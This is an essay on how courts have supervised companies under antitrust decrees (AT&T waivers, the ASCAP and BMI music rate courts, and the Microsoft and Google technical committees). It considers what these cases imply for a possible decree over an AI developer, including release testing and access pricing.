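In 1981, Judge Harold Greene of the federal district court in Washington was midway through the AT&T trial, the largest antitrust case the country had seen, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*. He therefore knew far more about the industry than a judge who enters a decree before hearing any evidence.

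The parties settled in January 1982, before Greene could rule. Their agreement, the *Modification of Final Judgment*, was formally a change to the 1956 decree, but it cancelled all of the old terms, citing "technological, economic and regulatory changes" since then. *United States of America v. Western Electric Company, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1982) records that Greene heard outside parties in June and approved the settlement in August. He also added terms of his own. AT&T's chairman, Charles Brown, later recalled at an event whose proceedings Columbia Business School holds that AT&T could have refused them, but was by then deep in the turmoil of reorganising.

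On 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional companies. AT&T kept its long-distance and manufacturing businesses and Bell Labs, and could now enter other industries. The regional companies still had a monopoly over local lines. To keep them from abusing it, the decree barred them, with no end date, from long-distance service, from information services such as electronic publishing, and from making telecommunications equipment (clause reproduced in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc*, Greene, 1987).

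The break-up of AT&T left seven local monopolies, and a court had to supervise them for twelve years. This complicates the case Vaheesan and Delrahim make for structural remedies.

### How a company obtained a waiver

The regional companies could ask for permission to do something that the decree prohibited. A typical request went through these steps:

1. The company sent its request to the Justice Department, which reviewed it before the court did. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1984), Greene explained that this gave the court the benefit of the department's expertise, kept it out of uncontroversial requests and left room to negotiate safeguards.
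2. Competitors and other interested parties commented on the request.
3. The department negotiated with the company, which often narrowed its plans to win the department's support. If they could not agree, the company could take its original request to the judge.
4. Greene applied one of two tests. If AT&T or the department objected, the company had to show "no substantial possibility" that it could use its monopoly to impede competition in the new market. If neither did, Greene asked only whether the change was consistent with the public interest.
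5. A party that lost could go to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

AT&T's objection alone was enough to trigger the stricter test. AT&T sold long-distance service and equipment, so it had a commercial reason to object when a regional company wanted to enter either business.

From March 1986, the U.S. Department of Justice used a shorter review for "me-too" requests, in which one company asked for a waiver that another had already received. The department checked only whether the new request raised any significantly different issue. By the end of 1995, the court had granted well over a hundred waivers, according to the department's *Response of the United States in Opposition to Petition*.

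Some of the disputes concerned details of network engineering. The regional companies wanted to centralise signalling, the exchange of data that sets up a long-distance call. Greene refused, and the seven companies and the Justice Department both appealed, as Silberman, a judge of the D.C. Circuit, recounts. In another case a company wanted to offer a "gateway" linking a customer in one telephone area to a computer in another. The lower courts held that this counted as long-distance service and needed a waiver, according to a government brief to the Supreme Court. Silberman's opinion for the appeals court (1990) began by calling the appeal "yet another in a stream of disputes" over the decree.

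These cases show how a decree's definitions become outdated. The drafters divided the industry into local service, long distance, information and equipment, but engineers kept designing services that combined them. A decree over an AI developer would have the same trouble with terms such as "model", "release" or "customer". If it required tests before a release, for example, someone would have to decide whether updating an existing model, or using a model only inside the company, counted as a release.

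### The triennial review and information services

The parties expected the restrictions to become outdated. The Justice Department had promised to report to Greene every three years on whether they were still needed, as Williams noted in a 1993 opinion for the D.C. Circuit. After a 1987 report, the companies and others asked Greene to lift all the restrictions, including the ban on information services.

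Greene removed only part of that ban. From March 1988 the regional companies could transmit information supplied by others but not supply their own. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Regional Phone Firm Curbs Must Remain, Greene Says*, Greene compared this to a French law written out of fear that a telephone company could take over the country's information system if it both gathered and transmitted information.

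In 1990 the D.C. Circuit held that Greene had to approve a change that no party contested unless it was certain to lessen competition. Greene applied that rule in July 1991 and lifted the rest of the ban, about four years after the review, even though no party to the decree had opposed lifting it. The worry about a company that controls both the information and the channel was reasonable, and people have the same worry about AI companies today. But Greene was making a decision about the future of the country's media in a case about telephone monopolies, and a higher court had to correct him before the decree could change.

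The reviews did not continue on schedule. When BellSouth, one of the regional companies, complained about this in 1995, the U.S. Department of Justice replied in its *Response of the United States to Motion of Bellsouth Corp.* that Greene had given it "complete discretion" over whether and when to file another report. A promise of regular review is worth little if the party that made it can let it lapse, so a decree over an AI developer would need review dates that bind the government as well as the company.

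### How long the companies waited

Greene already had thirteen waiver requests to decide in 1984, the first year after the break-up. The department completed a record 46 reviews in 1988, but fewer than forty in the three years from 1992 to 1994 combined. It completed forty in 1995 alone, but the companies submitted so many new requests that year that the backlog did not shrink.

Individual requests could take much longer than anyone had intended. The House Judiciary Committee's *Telecommunications* (1995), the record of a hearing that May, describes one from Ameritech, the regional company for the Midwest. On 30 September 1986, Ameritech applied for a waiver to fund a manufacturer's research in return for royalties on the resulting products. The D.C. Circuit sent the matter back to Greene in 1993, and in March 1995 the department recommended approval with conditions. One of them required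 a company to pay no more for such a product than other buyers did, so that it could not secretly subsidise the manufacturer. At the time of the hearing, more than eight and a half years after the application, Greene had still not decided. A group of 22 small manufacturers supported the waiver because they wanted the money for research.

Ameritech made a more ambitious request, which moved faster. At the end of 1993 it asked to offer long-distance service in a limited trial, in return for helping competitors enter its local markets. Ameritech negotiated with the department for a year before the plan went out for public comment, and the department sent it to Greene in April 1995. The trial would cover Chicago and Grand Rapids, Michigan. AT&T had meanwhile applied to sell local service in both cities, and Ameritech's general counsel, Thomas Hester, complained that AT&T needed only a fairly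 routine application to compete for all of Ameritech's business. This is an example of Epstein's objection, because the decree held Ameritech back while its competitors moved ahead.

The department denied that it was mainly to blame. In its reply to BellSouth, it pointed out that companies often chose to narrow their requests during the review and could have taken the original version to Greene at any time. It had also offered to accept changes to the procedure, including direct filing with the court and timetables for its own reviews. These are fair points, but the offer of timetables also shows that the procedure had run for more than ten years without deadlines for the department, even though every request depended on its review.

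Rubin and Dezhbakhsh (1995), in *Costs of delay and rent-seeking under the modification of final judgment*, tried to weigh the costs of the court's waiver process against its benefits. They found that the court eventually approved most requests. They concluded that even if every decision was correct, the delays cost much more than any reasonable estimate of the benefits. Uncertainty added to the cost, as did rent-seeking, meaning the money companies spent trying to win or block waivers.

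The high approval rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies changed their plans to satisfy the department and may never have submitted the plans most likely to fail. The review could therefore have prevented some harm without refusing many requests. The comparison also covers only the waiver process, not whether the country would have been better off without the break-up. The Ameritech cases do, however, support Rubin and Dezhbakhsh on the narrower question of speed.

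As a remedy, Henry Hyde, the committee's chairman, proposed a bill in 1995 that would give the department 180 days to decide whether a regional company could enter long distance or manufacturing. If the department missed the deadline, the company could enter automatically. The government would also have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the company was dangerously likely to monopolise the new market, whereas under the decree the company had to prove that it was not.

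### What the decree achieved while Congress debated

The court's defenders could point to lower long-distance prices. Rates fell by 30 percent in the three years after the break-up, according to figures from the Federal Communications Commission's chairman, Mark Fowler, in a news report collected by the Congressional Research Service (1987). The price of a five-minute call from Pasadena to Ann Arbor fell from $2.53 to $1.68. Local rates rose by about $5 a month over the same period, which outweighed the long-distance savings for residential customers. Regulators were also shifting costs from long-distance to local bills, so competition explains only part of the fall in long-distance rates. Still, the share of homes with a telephone rose slightly, to 92.3 percent, which suggests that higher local bills did not lead many people to give up their phone service.

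Customers could now choose their long-distance carrier. Even a letter from the regional companies' side in the House Judiciary Committee's record agrees that they chose freely and switched for better offers. The equipment market opened too. Timothy Regan of Corning, a glass and fibre manufacturer, told the committee that the industry had thousands of companies. Congressman Bob Goodlatte remembered AT&T's chairman warning in the 1970s that other firms' telephones could damage the network. Goodlatte said time had shown that the danger was to monopolies. The 1956 decree had opened Bell's patents without creating this competition. In 1984, by contrast, the local companies no longer belonged to the same group as Western Electric and had no reason to buy only from it.

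Manufacturers disagreed about whether to keep the restrictions. Goodlatte produced a list of more than 150 that wanted the regional companies allowed into manufacturing immediately. The industry's trade association said that most of its members opposed fully removing the restrictions at that point, because investors might avoid any manufacturer without a regional company behind it. The U.S. Department of Justice told Congress that real competition "must precede" real deregulation. It wanted the actual state of the regional companies' local markets assessed before they entered long distance.

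Congress could have settled the matter at any time. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Antitrust Reform Act of 1992* would have let the attorney general decide the companies' applications. Walker's *Missed Connections* describes another bill, H.R. 3626, which passed the House in 1994 but failed in the Senate. Congress finally passed a law in February 1996, fourteen years after the settlement. Anyone who thinks the court was slow has to compare it with Congress, which took longer to act at all.

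The Telecommunications Act of 1996 replaced the decree's restrictions with statutory ones. The regional companies could immediately offer long-distance service outside their own territories. Inside those territories, they first had to meet a list of conditions and get approval from the Federal Communications Commission. Waivers that Greene had already granted remained valid. A court had worked out an arrangement that the legislature then gave to an agency, much as in the New Jersey housing cases that Sabel and Simon describe.

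The prospect of legislation also slowed the court. In July 1994 four regional companies asked Greene to end the decree altogether, and he still had not ruled when Congress acted. In January 1996 three companies asked the D.C. Circuit to force rulings on their pending motions before the new law took effect. The Justice Department answered that a judge may reasonably put off a question that Congress is about to settle. That was sensible in February 1996, when both houses had already passed the bill. Applied earlier, the same reasoning would let a judge delay a case for years over bills that never pass, which is a risk for an AI decree because Congress has many AI bills before it.

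### Court time and AI releases

Frontier AI developers now release models much faster than Greene's court decided waivers. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and announced the next version about five months later, in November, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was setting records on mathematics tests in September, and by November, about two months later, the company had published *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

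Ameritech's trial plan took about 15 months to get from the company to the judge. At that pace, a request filed on the day Claude Fable 5 came out would reach a court in September 2027. A request left pending as long as Ameritech's royalty waiver would still be undecided in January 2035. Even Hyde's 180-day deadline, which was meant to fix the delays, is longer than either interval between models.

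A court therefore could not approve each model through anything like the waiver procedure. A decree could instead require certain tests before every release, with a technical committee handling routine questions and the judge resolving disputes about the tests. Judges can also act quickly when they need to, as when they sign interim orders within days of a merger settlement. The waits in the AT&T case came largely from negotiation, comments by rivals and the lack of deadlines. Better drafting could shorten such waits, but it could do less to speed up contested changes to the decree itself, because both sides are entitled to present evidence and appeal.

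The effect of a delay also depends on what the company may do in the meantime. Under its decree, AT&T had to stay out of the new business, so customers lost a possible competitor but nobody was in physical danger. If an AI developer had to wait, the public might go without a useful and harmless model for months, but if it could release the model while the court considered an objection, millions of people might be using it before the judge ruled. Hyde's automatic approval would be a poor rule for a model that might help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. For that kind of risk, the decree would have to make the developer wait until the model had passed the tests, and give whoever checked the results a deadline of days or weeks.

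## Whether a court can set prices and access terms: the music rate courts

The AT&T decree kept companies out of certain businesses, but the decrees over the music licensing societies ASCAP and BMI reach further into ordinary trade because they bring a judge into price disputes. Both societies have been under decrees since 1941, the longest record of a court doing this kind of work.

### How the societies came under decrees

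Composers and publishers formed ASCAP in 1914 because none of them alone could track all the theatres, dance halls and taverns that played their songs. The radio industry's trade association campaigned for years against the bargaining power ASCAP gained from its blanket licence. The Justice Department sued ASCAP without success in 1934 and tried again in 1941, calling the licence "an illegal copyright pool", as the law professors Noti-Victor and Tang recount in *Antitrust Regulation of Copyright Markets*.

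Broadcasters had set up BMI in 1939 as a rival to ASCAP. It signed songwriters whom ASCAP had excluded, many of them in country music and early rhythm and blues, and by 1941 its catalogue was large enough for stations to boycott ASCAP. The department also sued BMI. The broadcasters protested that they had only created competition, but radio stations could also have used their control of the catalogue against whatever medium came after radio.

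Both societies settled in 1941, so the government never proved its case. The decrees let the societies keep their whole catalogues but barred them from holding exclusive rights, so a songwriter could still license a station directly. They also required similar prices for similar customers, but did not say who would decide what a fair price was. Amendments to ASCAP's decree in 1950 and BMI's in 1994 gave that decision to rate courts and gave customers an automatic right to a licence. The 1994 amendment changed a later BMI decree, from 1966, which had settled a second lawsuit.

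### A rate case from start to finish

The clearest account of a rate case is *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. North American Concert Promoters Association* (2026), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York. The association's members put on most of the country's large concerts. From 1998 they paid BMI a licence fee of 0.3 percent of ticket sales at venues with fewer than 10,000 seats and 0.15 percent at larger ones, for an average of 0.21 percent. In August 2013 BMI gave notice that it would end the licence.

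BMI's decree gives it 90 days to quote a fee once a customer applies in writing. In 2014, the promoters and BMI agreed to keep the old rates for the time being rather than ask the judge for an interim fee. They negotiated for years without success, and BMI went to the federal district court in Manhattan in 2018. The promoters offered between 0.21 and 0.275 percent of ticket sales. BMI wanted 0.8 percent of a much wider pool of revenue that included ticketing fees, luxury boxes, VIP packages and sponsorship.

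The trial took five weeks. BMI had to prove that its quote was reasonable, and when it failed, the judge had to set the fee. The legal standard is "the price that a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree to". Judges look for that price in comparable contracts, known as benchmarks. They ask whether the rights, parties and economic circumstances were similar, and whether the market was competitive enough for the price to be a useful guide.

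To compare the contracts, BMI's economist converted them all to percentages, because some charged a fixed sum per ticket and others a percentage. She also adjusted for how often concerts used each society's songs. She reasoned that if a promoter would pay ASCAP $5 for a concert that used twice as many BMI songs as ASCAP songs, it should pay BMI $10. Small errors can change the result substantially. The promoters' economist showed that changing one small society's estimated market share by four percentage points doubled the fee that its contracts implied for BMI.

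Judge Louis Stanton arrived at implied rates between 0.21 and 0.54 percent. In March 2023 he chose 0.5 percent and accepted most of BMI's wider definition of revenue. The appeals court threw out both decisions in February 2026. It found that every American contract in evidence had used ticket sales alone, and that Stanton had given no good reason to depart from that. It also found that he had not explained how he weighed the contracts and seemed to have relied most on the least comparable ones. By the appeals court's own calculations, the rate would be 0.38 percent, or 0.33 percent if the contracts with BMI and ASCAP counted double, but it left the final figure to the district court.

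The opinion also explains why no correct price exists. There has never been a competitive market in these licences to take prices from. Competition tends to push prices towards the cost of serving one more customer, but letting one more promoter use a song costs almost nothing, and a price of zero would leave songwriters unpaid. The promoters also have market power, and when both buyer and seller are powerful, economic theory gives a range of possible prices and no way to pick one. The judge's realistic task is therefore to start from what similar parties have agreed before and stop a society from using its power to charge far too much.

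This is a much more modest job than finding the right price, but it still takes a long time. In August 2026, BMI asked the Supreme Court to hear the case (Lisa Blatt, *Certificate of Word Count*, 2026). By then, the promoters had used BMI's music for more than twelve years without a final fee.

### Two judges and one customer

Pandora, an internet service that streams songs chosen for each listener, had disputes with both societies at about the same time. Judge Denise Cote heard the one with ASCAP, and Stanton heard the one with BMI.

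| | ASCAP and Pandora | BMI and Pandora |
|---|---|---|
| Years covered | 2011 to 2015 | 2013 to 2016 |
| The society asked for | 1.85% of revenue for 2011 and 2012, 2.5% for 2013, 3% for 2014 and 2015 | 2.5% |
| Pandora offered | 1.7% | As little as 1.7% |
| The judge set | 1.85% for all five years | 2.5% for all four years |

The ASCAP figures come from Cote's March 2014 opinion, reproduced in Justia's *United States of America v. American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers*. The Benton Institute's *Ruling in Royalty Case Gives BMI a Victory Against Pandora* gives the rates requested in the BMI case and the 1.75 percent that Pandora had previously paid BMI. The two catalogues are about the same size, but for every $100 million Pandora earned from 2013 to 2015, it owed ASCAP $1.85 million and BMI $2.5 million.

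The judges disagreed mainly about one set of contracts. Large music publishers were unhappy with the rates ASCAP and BMI could obtain, and had tried to withdraw their digital rights from the two societies while leaving other uses, such as radio, with them. Sony/ATV and Universal then negotiated directly with Pandora and got higher rates. Pandora said it had signed under duress. Cote disregarded the contracts, according to the NMPA, the music publishers' trade association. She also did not think Pandora's popularity was a reason to pay songwriters more, since much of its success came from its own technology for choosing songs.

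Stanton used the 2013 Sony/ATV and Universal contracts as his benchmarks, as the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. Pandora Media, Inc* (2015) explains. In a passage quoted by Complete Music Update, he observed that rates had "sharply increased" once negotiations were free of the rate courts. He treated the higher rates as evidence of what the music was worth. He also refused to give Pandora the terms BMI offered to radio stations with online services, because "Pandora is not radio".

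If prices rise when the court is absent, the court may have been holding them below their fair level, or the seller may be using the power that the court was there to restrain. It is impossible to tell which from the contracts alone. The 2026 concert ruling leans towards the second explanation, at least while the decrees last, because judges cannot assume that a society's market power no longer matters.

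The Second Circuit upheld Cote's rate in the case between Pandora and ASCAP on 6 May 2015. It also confirmed that publishers could not withdraw songs from ASCAP for some uses and leave them in for others, according to Justia's *Pandora Media v. American Society of Composers, Authors & Publishers* (2015). The appeals judges asked only whether Cote had clearly erred in weighing the evidence, so another judge could still reach a different figure, as Stanton did three weeks later. Pandora dropped its appeal against Stanton's ruling that December, when it signed a new licence with BMI.

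### What the record of outcomes shows

Noti-Victor and Tang looked for every case in which a court had set a fee under either decree. They found twelve for ASCAP and four for BMI. In just under 40 percent of the sixteen, the judge matched the customer's figure or came close to it. In just under 30 percent, the judge chose a figure between the two sides' proposals. In two cases, the judge adopted the society's figure.

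These numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion. Two of the sixteen rulings set only interim fees, and another was about whether selling ringtones required a licence. The count leaves out BMI's victory over Pandora and was made before the appeals court overturned the concert fee. It also covers only disputes the parties could not settle, which may differ from those they did. The dispute between BMI and the cable music service Music Choice shows how uncertain the results are. Stanton first set a rate of 1.75 percent, which the appeals court rejected. He then set 3.75 percent, the court rejected that too, and the parties apparently settled.

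Noti-Victor and Tang put more weight on how rarely anyone goes to trial. Thousands of businesses hold licences, so almost all of them must have agreed a fee without a judge. Noti-Victor and Tang argue that both sides bargain more reasonably because neither can predict what a judge would do. They compare this with the licences Congress created for other uses of music, where an administrative board sets fees for a whole industry every five years. One of the board's proceedings lasted so long that the next round began before it had issued final rates. They also note that Congress usually bases such schemes on deals the affected industries have already made, whereas a decree comes from a government lawsuit.

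The threat of a trial probably restrains the societies, but cases are also rare because they are expensive. The customers in these cases were broadcasters, technology companies and trade groups. None was an individual bar or restaurant, although these need licences too, and few could afford a five-week trial over a modest fee. The rule that a society must charge similar customers similar prices protects them, because a large customer's victory can lower everyone else's bill.

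The threat of a trial also affects the contracts that judges use as evidence of a market price, because the parties negotiate based on what they expect a judge to order. In the concert case, BMI conceded that a 2018 contract between ASCAP and the promoters reflected what both expected Cote to order. An error in one case can therefore affect later contracts, which courts then use as benchmarks.

### New technology under old decrees

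BMI's decree was last changed in 1994 and ASCAP's in 2001, although most listeners have since moved to services that hardly existed then. The 2001 revision expanded and clarified the kinds of licence that ASCAP had to offer. It also explained how to decide whether two customers are similar, using factors including whether they compete and where their revenue comes from. A judge could apply the word "reasonable" to cable television, ringtones or streaming, so the parties, unlike the companies under the AT&T decree, did not need a waiver for each new technology.

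In 2010, for example, Cote had to set a fee for MobiTV, which supplied television and music channels to mobile phone companies. ASCAP wanted 2.5 percent of the phone companies' retail revenue, adjusted for how much music people used, and calculated that this came to $41 million for 2003 to 2011. MobiTV calculated about $300,000 for the shorter period from 2003 to 2009. The fee depended heavily on which revenue it was based on, and Cote accepted MobiTV's approach of using wholesale revenue from the programmes, because phone customers were also paying for a network that songwriters had not built.

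Courts have changed the terms of access as well as the price. DMX, which supplies background music to shops, licensed many songs directly from publishers and wanted to pay ASCAP only for the rest. ASCAP asked for $49 a year per shop, but the judge accepted DMX's proposal, which came to less than $14. The decrees had kept the societies from holding exclusive rights, so a customer could license songs directly from publishers, and the judge ensured that it saved money by doing so.

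A dispute over songs with several writers was resolved faster than any of these because it concerned the meaning of the decree rather than a price. Different societies often represent the writers of one song, and each has long licensed only its own writers' shares, so a station needs a licence from all of them. In 2016 the Justice Department concluded that the decrees required ASCAP and BMI to license the whole song and divide the money among the writers (Fortune, 2016). BMI challenged this before Stanton, who heard argument on 16 September, six weeks after the department announced the end of its review, and rejected the department's reading the same day. "Nothing in the consent decree gives support to the division's views," he wrote, as quoted in BroadwayWorld's *Sony/ATV Issues Statement in Response to BMI Rate Court Judge Ruling* (2016). An appeals court agreed in December 2017.

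That review had begun in 2014. In its *Antitrust Consent Decree Review*, the Department of Justice asked the public whether publishers should be able to withdraw some rights and whether arbitrators should replace the rate court. It left the decrees unchanged. A second review, part of Delrahim's effort to end old decrees, ran from 2019 to January 2021 and also made no changes. A decree can be adapted through interpretation but still be almost impossible to amend, because songwriters, publishers, broadcasters and streaming services each oppose changes that would cost them money.

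Until 2018 the same judge heard all of one society's rate cases, and Cote and Stanton became experts in the subject. That year, Congress replaced this arrangement with random assignment in the Music Modernization Act. Noti-Victor and Tang, who admire the rate courts, concede that it is "naïve" to count on the random assignment of thoughtful judges, and suggest writing more guidance into future decrees. Chayes saw random assignment as a protection against capture, but it also means a new judge has to learn the industry each time.

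### Songwriters and licensees

Songwriters complain that the decrees take away the ordinary right to refuse a bad offer. ASCAP and BMI must let a company use their music before it has agreed a price, and the company can keep paying an old rate while the case continues. When Stanton set the final concert fee, he refused to add interest for the years of waiting. After his Pandora ruling, ASCAP's president, Paul Williams, said that Pandora would "stop at nothing" to "shortchange songwriters" (MusicRow, *BMI Court Victory Yields Higher Rate for Pandora*, 2015). The societies also point to two smaller rivals outside the decrees, SESAC and Global Music Rights (GMR), which can refuse customers and charge more. In the concert case, after adjusting for the size of each catalogue, SESAC's contract with the promoters implied a fee of 0.4 percent and GMR's contracts 0.63 percent, compared with 0.21 percent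 for BMI's old licence.

Customers see the same figures as proof of what happens without a decree. The TVMLC, which negotiates for local television stations, told the Justice Department that until recently nothing had limited SESAC's ability to exploit its monopoly power. Stations and other customers have brought antitrust suits against both smaller societies, and SESAC accepted some regulation in private settlements. A concert promoter seldom knows in advance which songs an artist will play, so it needs licences from all four societies, including those with small catalogues.

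The customers have the stronger argument on one point. A society with less than 5 percent of the market should not be able to charge several times as much per song as its largest competitors, unless its customers have no practical way to avoid it. But this does not show that the court's rates are right. Radio Ink's *ASCAP Posts Record Results For 2025 After RMLC Settlement* reports record revenue of $1.945 billion for ASCAP in 2025, but that does not show the rates are right either, because nobody knows what ASCAP would have earned without a decree.

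Radio stations and the two large societies settled their latest dispute in August 2025. BMI's rate rose from 1.78 percent of revenue, less a standard deduction, to 2.14 percent for 2022 and 2.2 percent from 2026. The agreements run from 2022 to 2029, according to the Broadcast Law Blog, so stations learned in 2025 what they owed for music they had played three years earlier. The delay is inconvenient, but stations can set money aside, and the songs do not change in the meantime.

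### A hypothetical rate case for an AI model

This example and its figures are invented. Suppose one developer's AI model has become so much better than the others at legal work that software companies cannot compete without it. A decree requires the developer to offer anyone access for a reasonable fee. A small company with annual revenue of $4 million sells contract-checking software to law firms and applies for access.

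Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. The company expects to use 100 billion tokens a year. The developer quotes $10 per million tokens, or $1 million a year, and the company offers $4, or $400,000. The judge sets an interim fee of $6, and the company starts using the model while the case proceeds.

The trial comes two years later, about as long as BMI's case against Pandora took. The judge has three benchmarks:

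- A similar software company paid $8 per million tokens.
- A much larger customer paid $5 in return for a promise to buy a great deal.
- A rival developer charges $3 for a weaker model that checks three contracts correctly for every four that the dominant model does. Adjusting for this difference raises the figure to $4.

The judge counts the similar company's contract twice because it is the closest match. The average of $8, $8, $5 and $4 is $6.25, so the company owes another 25 cents per million tokens for the past two years, or $50,000.

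Up to this point, much of the music procedure carries over. The company had access from the day it applied, which may have kept it in business. The developer, which knows its own costs, had to justify the price it quoted. Other small software companies can now ask for the same price without a trial of their own.

The result is much less satisfactory if the product was changing all the time. Suppose that the developer's cost of running the model started at $4 per million tokens and halved every six months. A fee equal to cost plus half would have fallen with it, while the court's fee stays the same:

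| Months | Cost per million tokens | Cost plus half | Court's fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | $4.00 | $6.00 | $6.25 |
| 7 to 12 | $2.00 | $3.00 | $6.25 |
| 13 to 18 | $1.00 | $1.50 | $6.25 |
| 19 to 24 | $0.50 | $0.75 | $6.25 |
| Two-year total | $375,000 | $562,500 | $1,250,000 |

By the last six months, the company is paying more than twelve times the cost of serving it. Its payments over two years exceed the cost-based fee by $687,500, about a sixth of its annual revenue. A judge who noticed this could order a refund, but by then the company would have based its own prices on the interim fee and might have lost its customers or closed.

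The benchmarks fail for the same reason. In the concert case, Stanton could use a 2018 contract five years later because he found no evidence that economic conditions had changed much. A two-year-old AI contract would probably cover a model that the developer had since replaced several times. Newer contracts would cover different models, and the judge would have to estimate how much of any price difference came from better quality, lower costs or market power. Experts could adjust for how accurately each model checks contracts, as in the example, but another customer might care more about speed or coding.

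Charging a percentage of revenue, as the music societies do, would not solve this. It works for music because another play of a song costs the songwriter nothing. Fifteen percent of the software company's revenue is $600,000, the same as the interim fee for a year. If the company tripled its use of the model without earning more, the fee would stay at $600,000, but the developer would spend $1.2 million a year serving the company at the original cost of $4 per million tokens.

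A judge would do better to set a formula and let a technical committee update the price each month. One formula, cost plus 50 percent, raises the problem that the Second Circuit described in music. Running a model for one more customer may be cheap, but developing it costs an enormous amount, and economic theory has no rule for how much of that amount each customer should bear. The developer would also have good reason to argue that its costs were high. Another formula would require the developer to charge outsiders no more than it charges its own competing product. This needs no cost estimate, but the developer could raise the internal price on paper, since it would be paying itself.

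Price would be only part of the dispute. A song is the same whoever licenses it, but a developer could charge the approved fee and provide an older model, slower answers or a low limit on use. The decree would have to specify which version a customer is entitled to and how soon after release, much as a court has had to decide what search data Google must share with its rivals. A rule of equal treatment would help more here than a set price, because a technical committee can check whether two customers get the same model at the same speed.

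The automatic right to a licence would need the most change. ASCAP has no reason to fear what a radio station will do with a song, so the court can let the station play it before the fee is settled. An AI developer may have good reason to refuse a customer that seems to be planning cyberattacks, or to finish testing a new model before giving customers access. The decree would need an exception for such refusals and delays, and someone able to review them within days, because a small software company wrongly shut out could not wait two years for a trial.

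## Whether a court can see inside a technology firm: Microsoft and Google

Under a decree over an AI developer, someone would have to check tests before a release, or compare the service that two customers receive. Judges normally learn about technology from experts the two sides hire for a trial. That is enough for a single question, such as the price of a concert licence. A judge who supervises a software company needs to know, month after month, whether it is complying, even though its products keep changing and few outsiders understand them. The Microsoft judgment of 2002 created a technical committee for this purpose, and the judge in the Google search case ordered a larger one in 2025.

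### Microsoft's committee

Federal courts found that Microsoft illegally protected the monopoly of its Windows operating system, but an appeals court threw out an order to break up the company. The Justice Department and some states then settled. Their consent decree, entered in November 2002, required Microsoft to document its communication protocols, the rules by which computers running Windows exchange data with servers. Servers are central machines that do jobs such as storing an office's files. Without knowing these rules, a rival could not make server software that worked with Windows as well as Microsoft's own did.

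A judge could not tell from reading this documentation whether it was complete, so the decree gave the job to a technical committee of three experts in software design and programming, who could hire staff. *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the committee worked. By 2006 it had grown to 40 people, with offices near Microsoft's in Washington state and California. They interviewed employees, regularly read source code (the instructions that programmers write) and installed software at Microsoft's facilities to monitor data traffic. They also built tools to test the Windows Vista operating system and the Internet Explorer 7 browser before Microsoft released them. The committee met the judge regularly and set measurable targets where the decree had only general terms.

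The documentation still went badly. Early estimates put the work at nine months, but Microsoft had never systematically recorded how its protocols worked, and some of the engineers who knew had left. A project that began in 2005 compared the documents with the traffic between Windows computers and servers. Microsoft admitted to the judge that it had drastically underestimated the project's "complexity, cost, and duration", and the committee stepped in to supervise. Reviewers logged thousands of errors and gaps. The number of Microsoft employees on the work rose from 10 to 800 by late 2008, partly because European regulators had made similar demands. Sometimes the committee wrote the documentation itself and Microsoft adopted it unchanged. The decree was due to expire in 2007, but repeated extensions kept it in force until 2011.

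People disagree about what this achieved. Arnao and colleagues consider the committee essential to a successful remedy, and report that the court regarded it as the "lynchpin". Some of them work for the search engine DuckDuckGo and the advertising company adMarketplace, which have a commercial interest in a strong committee for Google. Epstein approved of the Microsoft decree, but mainly for its restraint. In 2007 the Justice Department thought that decree had worked, while California and several other states argued that it had hardly reduced Microsoft's dominance of desktop computers.

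The two sides were partly judging different things. The committee found the problems in the documents and got many of them corrected, but accurate documents do not guarantee that rivals will win customers. The Microsoft case is encouraging on the narrower question of whether a court can see inside a technology company. But the work took many people many years, and much of that time went into working out facts that Microsoft had not written down.

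### The judgment against Google

Google's search business is under court supervision through a litigated judgment, not a consent decree, because Google lost at trial and did not agree to the terms. The Justice Department and a group of states sued in October 2020, and more states, led by Colorado, sued in December. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside search results. It did this by paying phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers to make Google the default search engine. The payments exceeded $26 billion a year, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*.

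The governments then asked for a long list of remedies. Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, granted some of them on 2 September 2025 and refused others:

| What the governments wanted | What Mehta decided |
|---|---|
| The sale of the Chrome browser, and possibly of the Android operating system later | Refused, because Google had not used either to impose the illegal restraints |
| A ban on paying for default placement | Refused, because losing the money could cripple some of Google's partners, but the contracts may not be exclusive or tie a default for more than a year |
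| Access for rivals to search data | Ordered, with less data than requested |
| A right for rivals to use Google's search results and advertisements | Ordered, largely on ordinary commercial terms |
| Screens asking users to choose a search engine | Refused, because courts should avoid dictating product design |
| Bans on retaliating against others and on circumventing the judgment | Refused as too vague |
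| Reports on Google's investments | Refused as unrelated to the violation |
| A technical committee | Ordered |

Two of these refusals would matter a great deal for AI safety. A judge who followed Mehta's reasoning would hesitate to order a developer, after a trial, to build particular safeguards into a model, because that would be a requirement about product design. The judge might also reject a general duty not to evade an order's purpose as too vague. A developer could still agree to a design requirement in a consent decree, but the wording would have to be precise enough for a judge to enforce through contempt.

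Winning at trial also has advantages for a government over settling. When the two sides could not agree on the wording of the final judgment, they submitted rival drafts, and Mehta wrote his own. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains that he deferred to the governments where the evidence left him unsure, because a company that has broken antitrust law does not get the benefit of the doubt. In settlement talks, a company can reject any term it dislikes.

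Mehta entered the final judgment on 5 December 2025, more than five years after the first complaint. It took effect on 3 February 2026 and runs for six years. The federal government, the Colorado group and Google can end it sooner if all three agree that it is no longer needed to protect competition. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) also has an unusual provision for violations discovered late. For four years after the judgment expires, any of the governments with evidence of an earlier breach can ask the court to make Google comply for at least four more years.

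### How the judgment treats generative AI

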